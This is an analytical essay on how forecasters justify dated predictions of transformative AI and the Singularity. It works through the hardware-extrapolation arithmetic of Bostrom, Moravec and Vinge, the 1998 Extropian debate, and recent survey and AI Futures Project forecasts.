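# How forecasters justify dated predictions of transformative AI or the Singularity

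## What a dated prediction has to state

For more than seventy years, people have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would match or surpass humans. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that machines would pass his conversational test 30% of the time by 2000. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Such dates can affect how funders set priorities. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that his grant-making organization, the Open Philanthropy Project, would have ranked the risks of AI lower if he had not seen at least a 10% chance of world-changing AI within 20 years.

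Some forecasters back their year with a model. Others just name one, and two predictions from the late 1990s show the difference.

In September 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a mailing list to expect "first transhuman AIs 2020 CRNS". A reader, mjg223 (1999), asked in *Re: Singularity?* where the 2020 came from. Yudkowsky (1999), in a reply with the same title, explained that CRNS stood for "Current Rate No Singularity", and that 2020 was when he thought other AI researchers would get there if he was not in charge. He would have liked to finish by 2005, but his reply contains no calculation for either date.

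A year earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had shown the arithmetic behind his dates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He put the best computer of the day at 1.5 trillion operations per second and the upper bound for simulating a human brain at 10^17. Computers would reach that upper bound in about 2015 if their speed doubled every 12 months, or in about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months.

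Yudkowsky's readers had to wait until 2020 to check whether a transhuman AI existed, and they might have disagreed even then because he did not say what "transhuman" covered. Bostrom's readers could start checking his prediction on the day it was published. A neuroscientist could dispute his figure for the brain's processing speed, an engineer could track the speed of supercomputers, and anyone who preferred other inputs could calculate another date. However, his calculation only predicts when a computer will be as fast as a brain. Whether that computer will also be as clever is a separate claim.

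### The event

"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of the terms that forecasters attach dates to. In an essay for MIRI's blog (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought that use the word. Each makes a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

- **Accelerating change**, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. In the strong version it follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can therefore say with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.
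- **Event horizon**, the original sense, from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who expected the event between 2005 and 2030. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes different in kind. In the strong version it becomes wholly unpredictable, because foreseeing what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart.
- **Intelligence explosion**, from the statistician I. J. Good. Smarter minds can design still smarter ones. In the strong version each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits.

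Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's computing trend past the first smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts the other two schools, because the strong event horizon claim rules out such descriptions and an intelligence explosion would change the rate of progress. A trend line can therefore date, at most, the start of a Singularity. In its plainest sense, "Singularity" means the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress. Authors differ on whether runaway speed or unpredictability comes with it.

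"Transformative AI" describes an effect on the world instead of a kind of mind. Karnofsky defined it as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Or it could itself be the main driver, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Karnofsky conceded that this was still far from precise, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found four definitions then in use similarly imprecise. Open Philanthropy also said it did not necessarily expect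 the full impact within its forecast period, only that developments in AI might by then have more or less locked it in. Its example was the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although an observer then would have had trouble confirming that.

Survey researchers prefer the term "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked about feasibility, so a machine counts whether or not anyone adopts it. Definitions of HLMI vary, so dates from different surveys may not refer to the same event. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which requires only that machines collectively beat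 the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Karnofsky quotes a third version, which requires only that a system match the typical human in most professions.

A forecaster can consistently give each of these a different date. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a less demanding term than HLMI, since a system could transform the world through a few fields while remaining poor at others. Its date should therefore usually be earlier. The Singularity could come before or after HLMI. Machines could take over AI research without doing physical work, whereas HLMI covers every task, including wiring a new house, which Grace and colleagues' respondents put 17 years away. A forecaster might reasonably say 2032 for transformative AI, 2035 for the Singularity and 2045 for HLMI.

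Some forecasters give different dates for different milestones. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, while LessWrong's *Singularity* page gives 2045 as his year for the Singularity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gives even odds of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He means an artificial agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, so a report of his date for AGI has to specify which kind it means.

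### The parts of a justification

Once the event is clear, a forecaster arguing for a date needs several more things. Bostrom's estimate includes an example of each.

| Part | What the forecaster has to state | Bostrom (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What will happen | A machine matches the human brain |
| Measure | Which quantity to track | Operations per second |
| Trend | How fast the quantity grows | Doubles every 12 to 18 months |
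| Threshold | The value at which the event happens | 10^17 operations per second |
| Linking assumption | Why reaching the threshold brings about the event | Given the hardware, the abilities can follow |
| Conditions | What must stay true meanwhile | Computer speed keeps growing at the old rate |

The linking assumption is the part forecasters are most likely to leave out. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 published dates and found a category of argument they labeled "Moore's law hence AI", in which computers reach some key property of the brain and AI then exists. This treats AI as what they call grind, a matter of enough work and money. People predict grind fairly well but predict insight badly, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. The argument therefore holds only if the forecaster has shown that AI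 needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step is often missing. The roboticist Hans Moravec did offer a linking claim, which might be wrong but which critics can dispute directly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he contended that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

A forecast's threshold can be uncertain even when its measure is good. The AI Futures Project long relied on the time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines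 Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does.

The choice of measure also affects the predicted date. In their November update, Lifland and Halstead's team used several methods to predict when AI could replace human researchers. Extrapolating from AI staff's reports of how much the tools speed up their work gave mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that matched an outside estimate of how much AI had already accelerated progress, gave a median of February 2027, more than a year earlier.

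### Moore's law and the arithmetic of waiting

Most of the older dates rely on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Forecasters extended the name to computing speed in general, often with a doubling time of 18 months. Armstrong and Sotala call the law a non-causal model because it describes an observed regularity without explaining its causes. They considered what changes to history would have broken the trend, and concluded that it depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. People also quote the law loosely. In July 1998 *Re: The Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, credited 20 years of Moore's law with another factor of a million. That requires a doubling time of 12 months. At 18 months the factor is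 about 10,000, and at two years about 1,000.

The calculation itself is short. If a quantity has the value P today and doubles every D years, then after t years it stands at P × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

**date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)**

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. For Bostrom, 10^17 divided by 1.5 × 10^12 is about 67,000, or 16 doublings. These take 16 years at 12 months each and 24 years at 18 months each. Counting from 1998 gives 2014 and 2022, within two years of the dates he gave.

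His estimate of the brain's computing power could plausibly be wrong by a factor of a thousand, since Moravec's estimate, 10^14 operations per second, was a thousandth of Bostrom's upper bound.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Wait at 18 months per doubling | Wait at 36 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6 | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10^17 | 16 | 24 years | 48 years |
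| 10^20 | 26 | 39 years | 78 years |

A thousandfold error in the threshold is ten doublings, so with a doubling time of 18 months it moves the predicted date by about 15 years in either direction. A tenfold error moves it by five years. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so if the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the wait is twice as long. Forecasters can therefore know very little about the threshold and still produce a usable date, provided that the trend holds and some threshold exists.

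The AI Futures Project changed both inputs in spring 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. These changes were among the reasons his median date, the date by which he gave the milestone a 50% chance, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model is more elaborate than the formula, but the formula shows that the change in doubling time has the larger effect. Suppose the present horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. The old inputs give a wait of 69 months. The faster doubling time alone cuts that to 50 months, and the lower threshold cuts it by another six.

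All this assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the formula gives a date that is too late. In some models of population and world output, growth even reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Single years, ranges and probabilities

Bostrom's two dates raise the question of how sure a forecaster is. A single date such as 2029 gives no indication of this. A range such as Vinge's indicates some doubt but rarely how much, since the forecaster may be certain that the event will fall within it or may think this only more likely than not. Armstrong and Sotala ran into this problem when they reduced each prediction to a single year. They took the midpoint of every range, and had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or a deadline. This made the predictions comparable but discarded whatever the forecasters had said about their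 uncertainty.

A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over all possible years. Nobody can write one down from intuition, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The result for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A headline that gives only 2047 omits the 2027 figure, which is arguably more useful to anyone who has to prepare.

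Probability distributions over arrival dates are usually skewed toward later dates, because the event can't happen in the past but could be a century or more away. The most likely year, the mode, is then earlier than the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario, to say that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had presumably assumed that the year in the title was the forecast.

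A forecast stated as a probability is also harder to prove wrong. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" by 2036 is consistent with either outcome. The Brier score, a common scoring method, is the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of exactly 10% would score 0.01 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036 and 0.81 if it has. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 in both cases. A single result is weak evidence of which forecaster reasoned better, and building a track record takes many forecasts, preferably including some that fall due early.

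Conditions make scoring even harder. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If a major war disrupts science, those dates are neither right nor wrong. Lifland and Halstead's team made their 2027 forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urged the industry to pause or slow down. If the industry does so, 2027 could pass without any such AI and the forecast would not be wrong.

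An unconditional forecast also requires the probability that the condition fails. Say a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The forecaster therefore thinks the event is likely by that date if nobody slows down but less likely than not overall, without having changed their view of the technology.

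## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and the debate of 1998

Vinge took the central argument of his 1993 essay on the Singularity from I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

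The argument for the explosion works equally well whether the first machine appears in 1990 or in 2390, so it can't support the date. Good gave the date among his conclusions, which he introduced as "primarily the opinions of the writer". Some of his figures do bear on it. He expected large computers to run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, and he expected teams of people and machines to achieve enough to attract large grants. He thought $100 billion might pay for a simulation of a whole brain, at $10 per artificial neuron. But he doubted that anyone would raise more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had supposedly been worth to the world, or £100 million, which is less than 1% of the sum he needed. To turn these figures into a date, he would have had to estimate how fast the price of an artificial neuron was falling, and he didn't. He couldn't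 use Moore's law either, because he finished his paper in May 1964, the year before Moore published his observation. His guess that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reinforcement has held up better than his date.

Good's predicted date also slipped by about 15 years between 1962 and 1970. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he offered 1978, "for what it is worth". He based his cost estimate on the number of neurons in the cortex but gave no reason for the year. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he expected the machine "within a few decades", in about 1993 or 1994.

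### Vinge's extrapolation

In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four ways technology might create greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent. People might be linked so closely to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

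The first three depend on better computer hardware. Vinge wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades, and based on this trend he believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That is nearly all of his explicit argument for the date. Unlike Bostrom five years later, he did not state a present speed, a doubling time or a threshold, so nobody can redo his calculation with other inputs.

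He also saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence. More routes make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but the gain here is smaller than it looks, because three of the four would be blocked if hardware stopped improving.

Vinge named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years. Someone who keeps predicting an event "within thirty years" can't be proved wrong, because the deadline moves with each repetition. To avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. This was an improvement because critics could hold him to his forecast after 2030.

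However, the window doesn't quite match the sentence it was supposed to clarify. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, and Vinge didn't explain why his window ended seven years later, in 2030. He also went back to giving a relative date. In a short essay for a British science fiction convention in 1996, he wrote that computers would probably attain superhuman power "within the next thirty years", that is, by 2026.

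### From hardware to superhuman intelligence

Vinge needed two further claims to get from a hardware trend to a Singularity. The first is that human-level intelligence follows once the hardware is good enough. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before computers were as powerful as a brain, apart from the far-fetched possibility of a mind that ran very slowly on weaker hardware. He also thought that writing the software would probably be a tricky process with many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He didn't say how much more powerful, or how many years this would add.

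The other claim is that superhuman intelligence follows soon after human-level intelligence. Vinge said there was "little doubt" of this. The easiest route is to run a human-equivalent mind faster, which he called "weak superhumanity", and faster computers could produce it more or less directly. But he thought the world after the Singularity would depend on "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living the equivalent of a thousand years. If it wouldn't, forecasters can't use a trend in computing speed to date strong superhumanity, because speed alone wouldn't produce it.

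Even the hardware threshold was very uncertain. Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed about the brain's raw computing power.

- A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, computers would close that gap by about 2007.
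- Most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, so between 2002 and 2032.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. Computers might then fall short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap takes 33 doublings, which at 18 months each would last until about 2042.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits almost exactly inside Moravec's range for brain-level hardware. Vinge didn't say he took it from there, but if he did, he dated the hardware and left hardly any time for the software. Someone who thinks the hardware could arrive as late as 2032, and that the software will probably take longer, should not be surprised by a Singularity in 2040. The later end of the window is therefore harder to defend than the earlier one.

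Vinge described more carefully how he might be wrong. If the pessimists about neurons were right, or Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines were, there might never be a Singularity. In that case he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

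This kind of prediction is useful because readers could check it decades before 2030. The signs he gave of an approaching Singularity are vaguer, with no numbers or years attached. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived, and even radical ideas would spread faster and quickly become commonplace. He also expected the decisive event to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible, so a lack of warning in 2029 would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

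### The discussion of September 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought that people who discussed the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. To fix this, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and published the exchange as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen people commented, and Vinge replied to them. Good, Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. From September 6 to 20, anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology met.

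Many commenters objected to Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable, and he softened this to "qualitatively less understandable". In a September 7 post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson then called timing the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might well appear sometime in the next billion years and lead to a world that is hard to imagine now. Vinge, however, expected superhuman AI within a few decades, and expected it to transform the world within a few years after that.

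Only the first of these expectations concerns the window of 2005 to 2030, and the commenters mostly attacked the second. Hardly anyone discussed particular years, though Yudkowsky said the window matched his own guess exactly, and the writer Damien Broderick reported that some scientists expected the event around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. The objections still bear on the window, because Vinge's trend continues only if engineers keep finding ways to improve chips, and his event requires machines that surpass humans. If either takes longer than he assumed, the event will come later.

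### Hanson's three arguments

Hanson began with the idea that smarter machines produce still smarter machines ever faster. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, with the task never getting any harder. If the first round takes a year, the second takes 1/1.01 years, the third 1/1.01² years, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would take 101 years in total, so the engineer's intelligence would be infinite by then.

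The result holds only if the difficulty stays the same. If each round is 1% harder than the one before, every round takes a year and intelligence grows by a steady 1% a year. If each round is 2% harder, the rounds get longer and growth slows.

Hanson thought tasks like this tend to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers' productivity improves more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. His most relevant example was Moore's law. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet chips had not improved any faster, because designing them had become harder too.

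That is a good argument against an explosion but a weaker one against Vinge's window, which only requires the old trend to continue. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, pointed out on the mailing list that engineers probably couldn't build current chips without the help of earlier ones. He therefore thought that using computers to design computers would naturally produce ordinary exponential growth, and saw no reason to expect anything faster.

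Hanson's second argument was that faster computers make some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but gives no reason for it to grow faster afterwards. An economy that grows at 3% a year and gains 10% from better computers stays 10% larger than it would have been, but it still grows at 3%. Hanson allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, an idea he had explored in his own work. But this would have been happening for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

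A supporter of Vinge could reply that computers speed up every year, not just once, and that a long series of jumps is the same as faster growth. Hanson's third argument answers this. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and he thought history contradicted this twice. Over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, progress sped up greatly while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. Over the following century, computing speeds rose enormously without much change in the rate of progress.

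### Finney's reply

The programmer Hal Finney answered this third argument on the same day. He doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. Many things affect the rate of progress, so it could have risen in the past for other reasons, and computers could still make a difference in future. Computers might not have affected growth yet because their total power was still so small compared with that of human brains. If computing power continued to grow with both Moore's law and the economy, it would exceed humanity's brainpower within a few decades and might eventually be billions of times greater. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might increase by a similar factor.

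Finney added that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead while others held back.

Hanson accepted that computers would make some difference, but said it wasn't obvious that it would be large enough for Vinge's scenario. Even if total computing power was what mattered and it kept growing at the same rate, output would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was as fast as Vinge meant. He added that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the speed at which society absorbed changes had long been a limit.

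Hanson's answer concedes a lot, since doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, which most people would probably call a Singularity. But Finney can count computers as extra brainpower only if they can solve problems about as well as people do, and a hardware trend can't establish that they will. Vinge left the same gap between hardware and software.

### More's two assumptions

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but he questioned what Vinge thought would happen next.

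He first challenged the assumption that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He thought that speeding up a human-level machine was probably easy, but that a very fast human-level thinker would still have a limited imagination and would still have to wait for the results of experiments. More noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists haven't managed to raise it. He saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better, unless they had fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Getting well beyond the human level might take years, decades or even centuries.

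Max More challenged the assumption that superintelligence would change everything within weeks. He argued that a superintelligent machine would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before they saw clear gains in productivity, because they first had to reorganize their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

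The first challenge matters more for the window. If More was right, human-level AI could arrive comfortably before 2030 and Vinge could still be wrong, because he had forecast greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge didn't really answer this challenge. He observed that most people he talked to found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step from there to superintelligence, then spent most of his reply on how human-level AI might never happen.

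Vinge did have an argument for the speed of the transition, which he had given in his essay and repeated to Bostrom. Life originally adapted by natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Computers can run simulations faster than human brains can, so Vinge thought a similar jump was plausible. But this analogy is based on only one earlier jump, and it provides little evidence about when the next would begin. He added that a slow transition would be much safer and he hoped for one.

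### Chislenko and the choice of trend

Alexander Chislenko's objection applies to many forecasts besides Vinge's. He wrote that people predicting the future had first looked at population growth. When that slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space. By 1998 they were looking at computer memory and speed. Each time, he argued, they naturally paid most attention to whatever was growing fastest, which was often just about to peak. Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

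He also argued that better hardware would not be enough on its own. If people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, he reasoned, a millionfold increase in memory and speed over forty years would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

Vinge agreed that people focus on the trends of the moment. But he thought there was "some external, objective excuse" for treating hardware as special, because powerful computers had a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence, while population and energy use did not.

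This is a fair answer to why computing speed in particular matters. It doesn't address the other half of Chislenko's point, that a trend can attract attention because it is at its steepest. A forecaster can be right that computing matters and still overestimate its future growth by extrapolating from that period. To rule this out, Vinge needed a reason to think the causes of the trend would last until 2030, but his only evidence was that the trend had been steady so far.

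### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his replies, Vinge described how he could turn out to be wrong. He imagined that it was 2050, there had been no Singularity, and someone had to explain why it had obviously been impossible all along. He thought the most likely explanation was what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of a software system increases only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware (its speed, bandwidth and memory).

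Vinge stressed that he wasn't claiming this was true, and that he had not said how anyone would measure the effectiveness of software. If it were true, it would affect his forecast because software would improve much more slowly than hardware. If hardware power H doubles every D years and software effectiveness is k × log₂H, then effectiveness rises by k every D years, which is linear growth, while hardware grows exponentially. Suppose today's hardware is a million times more powerful than the level at which software effectiveness would be zero. Making software twice as effective would require hardware another million times more powerful. That takes 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each. A forecaster who assumed that software improves as fast as hardware would have expected the same gain after a single doubling.

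The counterpoint would only delay the Singularity, as long as hardware kept improving. In Vinge's more pessimistic version, people would "go down in flames" every time they tried to build a large, complex system.

Vinge also suggested how to tell which future was coming. Painful software disasters would be some evidence for Murphy's Counterpoint, but some would happen in either case. A better sign was how people built their largest systems. Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they were still practicing "software engineering" with deterministic methods, but the Singularity was likelier if they had begun to use non-deterministic, biological approaches. In that case, the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later might be best described in animal terms. Two other signs were lasting technological unemployment and research organizations that were no longer short of scientists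 and engineers.

Vinge did well on the sign he considered best. The strongest AI systems are now neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing rule by rule, and their behavior is hard to predict in detail. He was more specific about this in an April 2005 talk, *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (Vinge, 2005), which listed neural networks and genetic programming among the biological models that hardware might finally be good enough for, and described programming as "an exercise in training/teaching". This is evidence that he understood which way software would go, but it doesn't help much in judging his dates, because he never said how long after the change in methods the Singularity would come.

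### Hanson's verdict and the last four years

On September 16, 1998, Vinge posted a summary of his position. He wrote that creating superhuman intelligence appeared to be "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress harder to understand than those of the past. He called it foolish to bet, but ranked the possible outcomes. He thought the most likely was a very fast transition through networks of many small computers. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software.

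Hanson gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but "is not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

This is a mostly fair description of Vinge's part in the debate. He defended the speed of the transition with an analogy but added no argument for the window of 2005 to 2030. His ranking even makes the window harder to understand, because someone who thinks the second most likely outcome is that the Singularity never happens shouldn't be very surprised if it hasn't happened by 2030.

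That verdict is too harsh on the essay. In 1993 Vinge had named a trend, explained why hardware mattered, and warned that software might lag behind it. He had also reported that experts' estimates of the gap between computers and the brain differed by a factor of ten million, and described what failure would look like. Good had done much less to justify his date. But Vinge left out the calculation, so readers could dispute his premises but could not see how he got from them to 2005 or 2030.

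Vinge later became wary of this kind of argument. In the 2005 talk, given in the first year of his window, he advised his audience not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", but to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. His scenarios included a collapse of computing and a leveling off of hardware, with Murphy's Counterpoint as a possible symptom of the latter. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a disaster, and placed it in the near future without giving a year. He also said people were still enjoying exponential growth in hardware, so the leveling off he had named in 1993 as a sign of failure had not appeared on schedule.

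At the end of 2026 the window has four years left. Vinge was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005, though few people would have disagreed. Forecasters differ on whether he will be right about 2030. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, about three years before the window closes. The median date for high-level machine intelligence in Grace and colleagues' survey was 2047, but that covers physical work too, so it doesn't mean the researchers expect Vinge to be wrong.

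What Vinge's own forecast implies now depends on how much probability he gave the window. Suppose he gave the event a 90% chance of falling within it, spread evenly over its 26 years, and a 5% chance of coming later or never. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the remaining four years hold about 14 percentage points of the original probability, compared with 5 for later or never. The chance that it happens by the end of 2030 is then about 73%. If he instead gave the window 70% and later or never 20%, the same calculation gives 35%. "I'll be surprised" is compatible with either set of numbers, so nobody can say whether a person who accepted his forecast in 1993 should still expect it to come true.

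People may still disagree in 2030 about whether Vinge's prediction came true. He thought that amplifying human intelligence, one of his four routes, was probably much easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch. He wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, but he didn't say how much better such a team would have to become before it counted as superhuman. A defender of the prediction could therefore argue that researchers working with the AI of 2030 meet his definition, even if the AI still can't replace them.

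## Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom: dates from brain-equivalent hardware

Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom both estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain, then worked out when computers would reach that speed. Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, began working on this calculation in the 1970s, and Bostrom wrote his own version in 1997. Kurzweil later used the same comparison. Vinge also based his date on faster computers but never showed how he calculated it.

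### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, so in his 1998 paper Moravec started with one part of it, the retina, which is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do the same. His estimate has four steps.

1. The retina processes about ten images per second, each with a million points. That makes 10 million detections per second.
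2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Scaling up by volume is the weakest step. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Scaling by the number of neurons instead, using his own figures of 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, would have given 10^12, a hundredth of his estimate.

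Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper, preferred to count neurons. He wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his neuron counts imply that it was too large, because they make the brain equivalent to fewer retinas and so reduce the computing it needs. He also tried a method that didn't use the retina, assuming that the cortex has about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, each carrying 100 signals per second, which gives 10^16 operations per second.

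Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He admitted that he didn't know whether relying on the retina might make his estimate too high or too low. Evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into the retina, or may have found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where tissue doesn't have to be thin and transparent. The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^16, a difference of 13 doublings, or about 20 years at 18 months per doubling.

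Moravec thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when it played chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, the efficiency would have been one three-hundredth, which would have sounded about as plausible.

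### Waiting for a $1,000 brain

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's threshold, and he expected them to pass it within a decade. He didn't think this would produce human-level AI, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

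Readers can redo the calculation with the price data Moravec published with the paper. The last computer on his list, a 1997 Gateway, delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS at the same price requires an increase by a factor of about 840,000, or 19.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | Year in which $1,000 buys 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2017 |
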